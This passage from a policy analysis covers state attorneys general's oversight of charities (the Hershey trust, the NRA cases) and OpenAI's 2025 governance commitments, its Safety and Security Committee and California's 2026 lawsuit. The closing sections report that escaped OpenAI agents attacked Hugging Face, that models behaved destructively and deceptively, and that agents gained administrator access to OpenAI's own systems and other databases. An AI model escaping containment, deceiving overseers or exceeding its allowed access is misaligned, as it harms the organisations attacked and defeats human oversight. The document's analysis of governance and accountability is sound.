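A case may start with a complaint, a newspaper story or a charity's own filings. New York's charities bureau once searched federal tax returns for charities that reported lending money to their officers or directors, which New York law forbids. It then sent those charities violation notices and made them recover the loans, without suing any of them.

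An attorney general's office usually begins by sending the charity written questions. If the answers are poor, it can issue a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is a formal demand for documents or testimony before a lawsuit is filed. If the charity refuses, the office may have to go to court, and enforcing a demand in another state is complicated.

The attorney general's office then negotiates with the charity, and this often resolves the matter. The charity signs a settlement, which many states call an assurance of voluntary compliance or an assurance of discontinuance, and promises specific changes. The office often files the settlement with a court, which can then enforce it. An attorney general can also influence the outcome of a dispute by taking a public position. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, its creditors argued they had a claim on the city art museum's collection,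 valued at around $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the art was in a charitable trust, and the bankruptcy court approved a plan that preserved the collection.

If talks fail, the attorney general can sue and ask a judge for a remedy, but most offices try to avoid this. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, 98% of offices reported using correspondence, 88% settlements, and 79% injunctions and other formal litigation. The survey did not measure how often offices used each method, so lawsuits may be much rarer than the 79% suggests. Offices are cautious partly because bad publicity can cut a charity's donations, and the attorney general is supposed to protect the charity's assets as well as enforce the law. This conflict could be severe at the OpenAI Foundation, because a lawsuit that lowered the value of OpenAI Group would also make the foundation poorer.

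States have obtained every major remedy at least once. The examples below come mainly from the *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024) by NASCO, the national association of state charity officials. The report describes a sample of cases from September 2023 to September 2024.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| **Injunction** | In 2002 a Pennsylvania court barred the Hershey trust from committing to a sale |
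| **Repayment** | In a California settlement, two people returned $1.7 million of the $2.4 million that a charity had paid them for past service |
| **Removal of directors** | In August 2023 an Illinois court found board members of a historical society unfit to serve, and in June 2024 it appointed a receiver |
| **Ban on serving** | In 2024 a New York court barred the former head of the National Rifle Association from its leadership for 10 years |
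| **Governance reforms** | In April 2024 the NRA Foundation agreed to new controls in a settlement with the District of Columbia |
| **Dissolution** | In June 2024 a California court dissolved the AERO Institute and gave more than $1 million of its assets to other charities |

The AERO Institute was meant to promote science education in schools but had completely abandoned that purpose. Two of its officers or directors had pleaded guilty to charges arising from an embezzlement investigation. Courts are much less willing to dissolve a charity that still does its work, as New York's attorney general found in the case against the National Rifle Association.

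### Pennsylvania stops the Hershey sale

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left most of his fortune in trust for a school for orphans. By 2002 the trust controlled 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and the trust's board wanted to sell that stake to diversify its investments. The company began soliciting bids at the board's request.

On August 12, 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to require court approval for any sale by the Milton Hershey School Trust. On September 4, before any bidder had signed a contract, Judge Warren Morgan barred the trust from committing to a sale while the case continued. An appeals court upheld the order two weeks later in an opinion by Colins (2002), *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*.

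The main harm Morgan identified was to Hershey's workers and its home town. A former chief executive had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider moving factories. There was little sign that the schoolchildren would suffer from a sale, or that they needed one. Morgan noted that in 1999 the trust's officers had told the court that the trust had more than enough income to run the school. He also thought the sale might conflict with Milton Hershey's intentions.

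The trust argued that an attorney general has no authority to block a lawful sale to protect the general public. The appeals court called this question important but did not answer it, because it had to decide only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds". Pellegrini, dissenting in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, agreed with the trust. He wrote that an attorney general may act for a trust's beneficiaries, in this case the school, and may challenge a sale once the trustees have agreed to one. But he said an attorney general is not a co-trustee and should not take part in the trustees' decision.

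The trust abandoned the sale, rejecting a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Morgan then declared the injunction moot and ordered the trust to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any future plan to sell control, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. No court decided whether the trustees had done anything wrong.

In the Hershey case, the attorney general stopped a disputed transaction within 23 days. The trustees may well have been the more careful side, and the dispute had little to do with weak oversight. In 2016 Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investment holdings. Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that this concentration was a "needless risk" for a fund meant to rescue needy children.

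For an AI charity, the most useful part of Morgan's reasoning concerns irreversible acts. He compared undoing a completed sale to putting a broken egg back together, and for that reason did not require proof that the harm was certain. An attorney general could make the same argument about publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall them. This use of the argument would be new, and Pennsylvania decisions do not bind courts in Delaware or California.

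### New York sues the National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) is a gun owners' organization that New York regulates as a nonprofit. Attorney General Letitia James sued it and several of its leaders in August 2020, alleging that they had spent its money on luxury travel, gifts and contracts for former employees.

James first asked the court to dissolve the NRA. Judge Joel Cohen dismissed that claim on March 2, 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022). Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association* quotes Cohen's explanation that the alleged harm fell mainly on the NRA and its members and donors. He added that narrower remedies could fix the harm and that the NRA could still do legitimate work for millions of people. An AI developer's failures could harm the public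 much more directly, so this reasoning might not fully protect it from dissolution. But a court would have the same reason to try narrower remedies first.

A jury decided the rest of the case in February 2024. It found that Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for three decades, had violated his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid about $1 million. The former finance chief, Wilson Phillips, owed $2 million. The jury also found that the NRA itself had failed to manage its assets properly, put false statements in its tax filings and violated the law that protects whistleblowers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

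Cohen decided on the other remedies after a second trial, held without a jury. James had asked for 20 governance reforms, and Cohen ordered 13 of them on December 11, 2024, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The NRA had to change its board elections, give directors more information and hire a court-approved outside compliance consultant, according to ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. Cohen refused to appoint an independent monitor.

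On June 2, 2026, the New York Appellate Division, First Department, rejected LaPierre's appeal in *People of the State of New York v. The National Rifle Association* (2026). It upheld both the repayment and a 10-year ban on his serving as an officer or director. LaPierre had resigned just before the trial and argued that this made a ban unnecessary. The judges disagreed because a defendant could otherwise resign and later "return to his old ways". Charity directors therefore cannot count on avoiding such a ban in New York by resigning.

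Most of this case was about misspent money, but one of Cohen's orders concerned poor supervision. He permanently barred everyone who had served on the NRA's audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from serving on it again, and he gave the full board the power to elect the committee, which the board's president had previously chosen. The barred members should have noticed the spending, but only the two former executives had to pay.

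The case also took more than four years to reach a final judgment and nearly six to get through the appeal. An AI developer might train several generations of models in that time, so a reform at the end of such a case could come too late to address the danger that prompted it.

### Settlements over weak oversight

States have been more successful at correcting poor supervision through settlements. In 2020, the District of Columbia sued the NRA Foundation, a charity affiliated with the NRA, alleging that the foundation had let the NRA take unfair loans, inflated management fees and grants without the oversight that the law requires. In April 2024, the foundation agreed to set up an audit committee separate from the NRA's and adopt its own conflict-of-interest policy. The NRA must now apply for grants in writing, and the foundation must send the attorney general its related policies and agreements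 until at least December 2026.

The charity in this case, like OpenAI's, is closely tied to a larger organization that could easily come to dominate it. The District responded by giving the charity separate people and written procedures, and did not need to prove that anyone had stolen anything.

Minnesota's attorney general has reached several similar settlements. The state alleged that the founder of Gateway STEM Academy, a charter school, had steered $300,000 to companies he and other insiders owned or controlled, and that directors had breached their duties by supervising him too little. In December 2023 the school's new board promised to investigate how this had happened and to train its members. Another charity, the Minnesota 100 Club, had made deals with insiders without checking that they were fair. It agreed the same month to hold regular board meetings and adopt written policies.

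The Minnesota case most similar to a safety failure involved Honor the Earth, an environmental charity that had to pay a $750,000 sexual harassment judgment. The state found that its former leaders had dismissed reports of misconduct, which is similar to ignoring a red flag. By February 2024 the charity had improved so much that the settlement mainly required it to continue those improvements.

These settlements show that attorneys general can treat weak oversight as a problem in itself, but not that the same methods would work for a dangerous technology. A competent lawyer can draft a policy on loans to insiders, and an accountant can check whether the charity follows it. There is no equally reliable test for whether a board is getting good information about an AI model.

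### Staff and caseload

The best national figures on charity oversight staff date from 2013 and 2014, when Lott and colleagues counted about 355 people, including support staff, overseeing charities in 48 states and other jurisdictions. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* page, which covers work up to 2026, lists no later survey of this kind.

| Full-time-equivalent staff | Jurisdictions, 2013–14 |
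|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

In more than half of the jurisdictions, fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff worked on all of the state's charities. Only 13 attorneys general had a separate charities bureau. The survey was anonymous, so it does not show how many staff Delaware or California had.

Staffing has probably not improved much since. Atkins and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that state resources for oversight "largely remain static", while the federal government approved more than 300,000 new charities between 2020 and 2023. If there are still about 355 regulators, that is more than 800 new charities per regulator.

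There is no comparable national count of investigations or lawsuits. In the survey's interviews with 39 offices, 62% named fundraising abuses as one of their most common areas of enforcement, and 36% named governance. An office with one part-time lawyer could hardly have run the NRA case, which included a four-week jury trial.

Small offices can partly make up for this by working together. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission, all 50 states and the District of Columbia jointly sued four sham cancer charities that had taken more than $187 million from donors. The plaintiffs shared the work of taking testimony and analyzing accounts. A defendant facing every state at once also has a strong reason to settle. Delaware and California also coordinated their reviews of OpenAI's restructuring. Joint action adds staff and bargaining power, but it adds technical knowledge only if at least one office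 has some.

### Discretion, elections and local jobs

An attorney general can decline to act, or can undo an earlier success, and outsiders usually can't challenge either decision. Hershey is an example of this too. Around 1990 the school's alumni association came to believe that the trust was diverting money from orphans. The attorney general investigated, agreed, and in 2002 signed a reform agreement with the school and its trustee. A year later the parties modified the agreement so heavily that they essentially rescinded it. The alumni association, which had helped pay for the investigation, sued to restore it. In December 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *In re Milton Hershey School* (Eakin, 2006) that the association had no standing. It could urge the attorney general to enforce the trust but could not challenge the decision to change the agreement.

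Some discretion is unavoidable, because no office could pursue every complaint. If a charity answers to two states, as OpenAI's does, one attorney general may still act when the other is reluctant. That protection is weaker if the two offices negotiate together and accept the same settlement, since both then have a reason to defend it.

Elections also raise doubts about attorneys general as enforcers. Fisher was running for governor when he blocked the Hershey sale, as PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* noted, and the sale was unpopular with local voters. Levy's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale* reports that he warned of a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue. James had campaigned on a promise to investigate the NRA.

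Court review of the evidence is the usual answer to concerns about an attorney general's motives, but not every case gets a full review. In the NRA case, LaPierre claimed that James had sued in retaliation for his political speech. The appeals court rejected this because public reports of wrongdoing had come before the investigation, which itself found ample evidence. The evidence got less scrutiny in the Hershey case, where a temporary order was enough to end the sale. Settlements, which seem to be how most cases end, get even less.

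A state may also want a company to prosper. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI begins by stating that the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and will generate more tax revenue as it grows. An attorney general who signs such a document knows that a harsh remedy might reduce those benefits. The same concern can also lead an attorney general to intervene, as in the Hershey case, where the charity's own plans threatened local jobs.

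An attorney general is more independent than the investors who can sue a PBC's directors, because the attorney general would not personally lose money if a lawsuit forced the company to take precautions. The state might collect less tax, but that is a much weaker incentive than owning the stock. Voters can also remove an attorney general who neglects the public, and many voters may care more about safety than about OpenAI's profits.

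### Technical knowledge

Few charity lawyers know much about AI. Lott and colleagues found that only 55% of offices provided technology training, by which they meant training in such things as databases, internet research and social media. Atkins and colleagues acknowledge that offices short of money find it hard to keep up with online threats to charities, and that large hospital mergers already require outside experts.

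Outside experts are the obvious source of help with AI too, but so far the states have arranged for them mainly to review transactions. Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to review OpenAI's restructuring. Moelis could judge whether the charity was getting a fair price, but judging whether a model is safe takes different skills. Under the 2025 agreement, California can hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense only to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control. If the attorney general wanted a specialist to examine how OpenAI tests its models, the state would probably have to pay first and try to recover the cost in a lawsuit under section 12598.

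An attorney general's office can investigate much of an oversight case without technical expertise. Minutes and emails will usually show whether the directors ever discussed a model's dangers, whether anyone sent them reports, and what they did with them. Expertise becomes essential when the question is whether those reports were any good. Even then, an attorney general could start with the company's own safety staff, who may have put their objections in writing.

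### Companies without a controlling charity

None of these powers clearly applies to a PBC that no charity controls, such as Anthropic. California's act covers charities and "other legal entities holding property for charitable purposes" (Government Code section 12581). A company that trades for profit does not seem to fit this description merely because its charter names a public benefit. Lott and colleagues' survey found that 67% of offices did not regulate hybrids of business and charity at all, and only 7% of jurisdictions required benefit corporations to register.

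An attorney general might be able to argue for oversight of particular assets, because some states supervise for-profit companies that hold property in trust for charity. If the terms of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund commit its shares to charity, a state could perhaps insist that Anthropic use them for that purpose. This would not give the state any say over how the directors run the rest of the company.

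States can still use the laws that apply to every business. California's unfair-competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI do not depend on a charity controlling the company, so the state could bring the same kinds of claims against Anthropic after a similar accident. Those laws address public harm and unlawful conduct, but they do not let an attorney general ask a judge whether Anthropic's directors gave safety enough weight, because section 367 reserves those lawsuits for stockholders who meet the ownership threshold. A state pension fund that met the threshold could sue, but only as an investor.

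## The 2025 commitments on OpenAI's structure

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its charity's control of the business. A new PBC would run the company, and the charity would hold a minority stake and hire staff for projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, when news of the plan emerged, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said that the charity would keep control.

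OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter ten days later that its board had decided this after deliberation, talks with civic leaders and "engagement" with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states. The states probably deserve most of the credit, but charity control also appealed to OpenAI's leaders as a defense against a takeover. Elon Musk had offered to buy the company's assets in February 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights for that purpose.

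The May 2025 promise also had a weakness. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a letter to both attorneys general that a PBC's directors have to balance profit against the mission no matter who elects them. If the charity dismissed a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. At the time, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The letter asked for an equally strong clause in the new company's charter. In October the attorneys general obtained one that covers only safety and security.

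OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General on October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed its restructuring. The two documents contain nearly the same list of about twenty promises, called the 2025 commitments here. The only parties to the memorandum are California and the OpenAI Foundation, so if OpenAI Group broke a commitment, California would probably have to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply.

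### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special shares called Class N stock, which give it the "sole power" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds them. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", and the difference is deliberate. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

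Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this vote to remove directors they consider too committed to the mission. That would be difficult. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation used its stake of about 26% to oppose a removal, holders of about 90% of the other stock would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Still, directors who expect to lose their seats may become more cautious, and the Foundation's percentage will fall as OpenAI Group sells more shares.

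OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or most of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors. These rights should survive a stock market listing because they are attached to the Class N stock, but the Foundation's board can give up that stock. California would presumably learn of this beforehand, since it is entitled to notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control.

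### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The board set out the committee's present authority in a September 2024 resolution. The 2025 commitments keep it as a committee of the Foundation rather than of the company it oversees.

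The committee reviews safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" throughout OpenAI. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in this area. The committee can also require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, managers could limit the committee's power by setting the thresholds high.

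It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models, so halting a release would not have prevented the attack. The committee could argue that pausing a dangerous test is a milder measure than halting a release, and that its authority over "development" would mean little if it could not do so. The argument is good, but the answer may depend on the contract and the 2024 resolution, both of which Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish in September 2026.

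The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. The chair may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the information that board regularly receives, plus anything else the board is told about safety and security. This is an improvement on 2022, when a director learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But the chair is entitled only to information that OpenAI Group's board receives, so if managers don't tell that board about an escaped model, they don't have to tell the chair.

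OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, on request and free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### What the attorneys general receive

Most of the other commitments give the states information. The table follows California's memorandum.

| | What OpenAI promised | What the promise leaves out |
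|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or moving a headquarters out of California | Model releases and safety incidents |
| **Meetings** | Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff four times a year | Any meeting with the Safety and Security Committee |
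| **Public reports** | A report by OpenAI Group on progress toward its mission, at least once a year | Required contents or an outside check |
| **Outside experts** | Payment by the Foundation for experts the attorney general hires | Any work except reviewing transactions that require 21 days' notice |
| **Disputes** | San Francisco Superior Court decides them | Fixed penalties for a breach |

The attorney general cannot veto a transaction after receiving notice, but can use the notice period to ask a court to stop it. Pennsylvania's attorney general needed 23 days to get a court order against the sale of Hershey. California might have slightly more than 21 days because the period begins only when the Foundation has supplied all the important facts. California is also entitled to advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority.

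The annual report is more demanding than the statement to stockholders that section 366 requires. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can cancel it without the other's written consent. In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI had not left out any important facts.

Some of the promises are weaker than they look. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from before the restructuring, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain calls the inclusion of the Charter an important concession. But the memorandum only requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use". Not For Private Gain concedes that the commitment to stop and help a rival would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to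 bind the company legally.

### Whether a charter can replace balancing

The mission-only rule in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". But section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance three interests. No court has decided whether a certificate can require directors to ignore two of them.

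The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), under which the board manages a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. Section 102(b)(1) also allows a charter to limit directors' powers in any way not contrary to Delaware law. An investor could reply that the rule is contrary to the balancing requirement in section 365(a), which is mandatory. Section 365(c) expressly lets a charter change its default rule, but section 365(a) has no similar provision, so lawmakers may have meant the balancing requirement to be fixed.

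OpenAI Group's best answer is that section 365(a) concerns how the board runs the whole business and does not require it to give some weight to all three interests in every decision. On this reading, the board can give stockholders' interests no weight in decisions about safety if it gives them a lot in decisions about prices, hiring and most products. Investors who bought stock after October 2025 also knew about the rule, or could have. A judge would probably be reluctant to strike down a clause that Delaware's attorney general negotiated, though the attorney general's view of the law does not bind the court.

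If a court struck the rule down, directors who delayed a release for safety reasons would probably still be protected. They could say they had balanced the three interests and given the mission the most weight, and the PBC safe harbor would very likely cover them. The rule matters more when directors approve a risky release because it will be profitable. They would probably win in court under ordinary balancing, but under the mission-only rule, minutes showing that they discussed revenue would be evidence of a breach.

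Careful directors can avoid leaving such evidence, because they can restate almost any commercial reason as a reason about the mission, such as the need to stay ahead of less careful companies. Some directors would sincerely believe the restated reason. A court would then have to decide what really motivated them, which is about as hard as proving bad faith.

The rule's scope is uncertain too. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that the charter does not define "safety and security decisions". Not For Private Gain wrote that the attorneys general had defined the term to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. The memorandum does include the committee's actions and decisions, but this is circular, because the committee's authority also depends on what counts as safety and security. The term clearly covers decisions about a model that can break into computer networks,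 but it might not cover decisions about a chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours or a contract with the military.

### Who could enforce the mission-only rule

The Foundation has the simplest remedy, since it can replace directors who break the rule. A stockholder might also sue, because directors may not knowingly violate their company's charter. Whether that stockholder would have to meet the ownership threshold is an open question.

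Section 367 applies the 2% ownership threshold to suits that seek to "enforce the balancing requirement". A stockholder who sues under the mission-only rule wants the directors to stop balancing, so one share may be enough. OpenAI Group would reply that the rule only tells directors how to balance in one kind of case, so the suit would still be one to enforce the balancing requirement and the plaintiff would have to meet the threshold.

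The same disagreement affects directors' protection from damages. The safe harbor and section 365(c) both concern the balancing requirement. If the mission-only rule replaces that requirement for safety decisions, directors may lose both protections for those decisions, and a knowing breach might count as bad faith. An investor seeking to overturn the rule would be asking the board to balance, and would almost certainly have to meet the threshold. The threshold could therefore hinder suits against the mission more than suits to enforce it, at least on safety. These are inferences from the statute's wording, and no court has tested them.

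The attorneys general hold no stock in OpenAI Group, and the memorandum gives California limited help. It states only that OpenAI Group's certificate "contains a provision" requiring directors to consider only the mission, which would remain true even if the directors ignored the provision. A state would do better to take action against the Foundation's directors, who must serve the mission and could breach their duties by knowingly leaving directors who ignored the provision in place at OpenAI Group.

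### One dangerous release

Suppose that OpenAI Group plans to release a model in three weeks and expects it to earn billions of dollars. A tester discovers that users can sometimes persuade the model to break into hospital networks. The release could still go ahead if any of these steps failed:

1. The tester's manager has to pass the finding on. A manager under pressure to meet the release date might treat it as a bug to fix later.
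2. Senior staff have to recognize a safety or security issue and take it to the Safety and Security Committee. If they are unsure, they will look at the contract on the committee's approval right, which the public has not seen.
3. The committee has to understand the danger. Its members are part-time directors, and they may depend on the people who built the model to explain the test results.
4. The committee has to vote for a halt. Only two of the Foundation's directors serve the Foundation alone, so any other committee member also sits on OpenAI Group's board and has duties to its stockholders.
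5. OpenAI Group has to obey. If it refused, the Foundation could sue under the contract or remove OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the people deciding whether to do so would be those same directors.
6. If the Foundation did nothing, an attorney general would have to find out. The 2025 commitments do not require OpenAI to report a dangerous model, a halt or a refusal to obey one, so the state might hear nothing until the next quarterly meeting, if then.

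By the last step, the model might have been in use for months. OpenAI could still withdraw it, unless it had published the weights.

The first two steps seem the most likely to fail, because the committee can't use its powers until somebody tells it about the danger. The fourth is harder to judge. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant could make the committee favor speed. The warrant's effect may be small, because the members do not personally receive the extra shares and a disaster could easily stop the price from rising that far.

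The committee has used its powers when problems reached it. Kolter testified on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not identify the models, and some of the delays may have happened before October 2025. His testimony is therefore better evidence that the committee is active than that the restructuring made it stronger.

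### The boards after one year

When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the company did this "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards are less likely to be as poorly informed as the old charity's board was, but they are also supervising themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training, given by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their two sets of duties.

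In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. On September 9 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom were also directors of OpenAI Group.

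Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated on the day of his appointment that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

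The appointment met Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on OpenAI Group's board. California instead requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board ("NFP" is the nonprofit). If "current" meant someone already a director in October 2025, adding Christiano did not satisfy California's condition. In its explanation, OpenAI promised that a second director would "transition" to serving the Foundation alone, which supports that reading. The more natural reading is that the person must be a director at the deadline, and Christiano was. But OpenAI reduced the overlap by adding a director, so nobody who served on both boards had to give up a seat.

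Christiano's expertise should help most with the committee's third step, understanding the danger. But he cannot outvote the directors who sit on both boards, and one more part-time member does not replace a staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee OpenAI Group. At Musk's trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the Foundation's committee is supposed to check OpenAI Group's work.

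The committee has already faced at least one difficult release. OpenAI had classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had not yet added safeguards for that level, although the framework calls for an update before any model reaches it. OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the committee has the final say on such releases. The committee therefore presumably allowed this one. OpenAI had by then restricted access to its test environments and added monitoring, and the committee may have had good reasons for its decision.

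OpenAI Group's annual report could have explained them. The first report was due by late October 2026, counting from the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published one by early September. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can do little to judge OpenAI this way without the report or the contract.

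### The verdicts

Both attorneys general were pleased with the concessions they had obtained. Jennings said OpenAI had accepted a structure requiring "primacy for safety and security". Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. They were judging their own negotiation on the day it ended, before anyone could know how the structure would work.

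OpenAI calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Foundation's formal powers make that claim defensible. It appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, while Anthropic's trust elects only four of seven, and its trustees have no power to halt a release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they appoint, which Anthropic's trustees do not.

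Critics disagree about what the states should have demanded. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, according to LAist. That would have removed the overlap, but a charity with no control over OpenAI Group could not have halted the company's releases. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said the result was contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the original plan.

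Its September 2026 review assessed twenty commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed it compliant on eight, and rated it "potentially noncompliant" on three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The review found no definite breach, but it could not confirm compliance with most of the commitments, mainly because so much of the evidence is private.

One of the three doubtful ratings, for the mission-only rule, is based on the Hugging Face attack. The attack is good evidence of poor safety practices but weak evidence that directors considered profit, because nobody has shown that the question reached the board. The rating for resources is better supported, though the fault may be the Foundation's rather than OpenAI Group's. OpenAI Group must supply what the Foundation reasonably asks for, and there is no sign that the Foundation asked for oversight staff and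 was refused. The third rating concerns independent directors. Altman is the only director who is also a manager, but others run companies that do business with OpenAI, including Vélez and Vince, whose companies are customers. The memorandum lets OpenAI Group's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which a group of critics published in October 2026, is harsher and less careful. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for charity control but not their intent, which is fair. Some of its other claims don't hold up so well:

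- It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The change that Fortune (2026) reported in February was to the mission statement in a tax filing. The memorandum fixes the mission by reference to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring. Dropping the word from a public filing may still reveal something about OpenAI's priorities.
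- It says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Its own details spread them over about two years, and two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were already being closed in 2024.
- It says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, but does not mention staff for the committee.
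- It describes a pattern of "self-dealing", citing a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned stock. Those interests create an obvious conflict. Whether the deal was improper depends on who approved it and whether the terms were fair, and the *OpenAI Report Card* gives neither.

A state could use its own powers to settle several of these disputes. California was entitled to a prompt copy of the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the staff of its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can ask about the committee's work at their quarterly meetings with OpenAI Group. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings warned in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California sued first, in November 2026, but did not base its lawsuit on the promises in the memorandum.

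## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, a little over a year after agreeing not to object to its restructuring. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets a California plaintiff add defendants whose names or roles it learns later.

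### The allegations

The case centers on the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. The California Attorney General alleges the facts in the complaint on "information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet had to prove them.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet deliberately tested them without the protections it builds into its public models, while assuring the public that the tests were under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

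The complaint lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases that hold health information. In one attack, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

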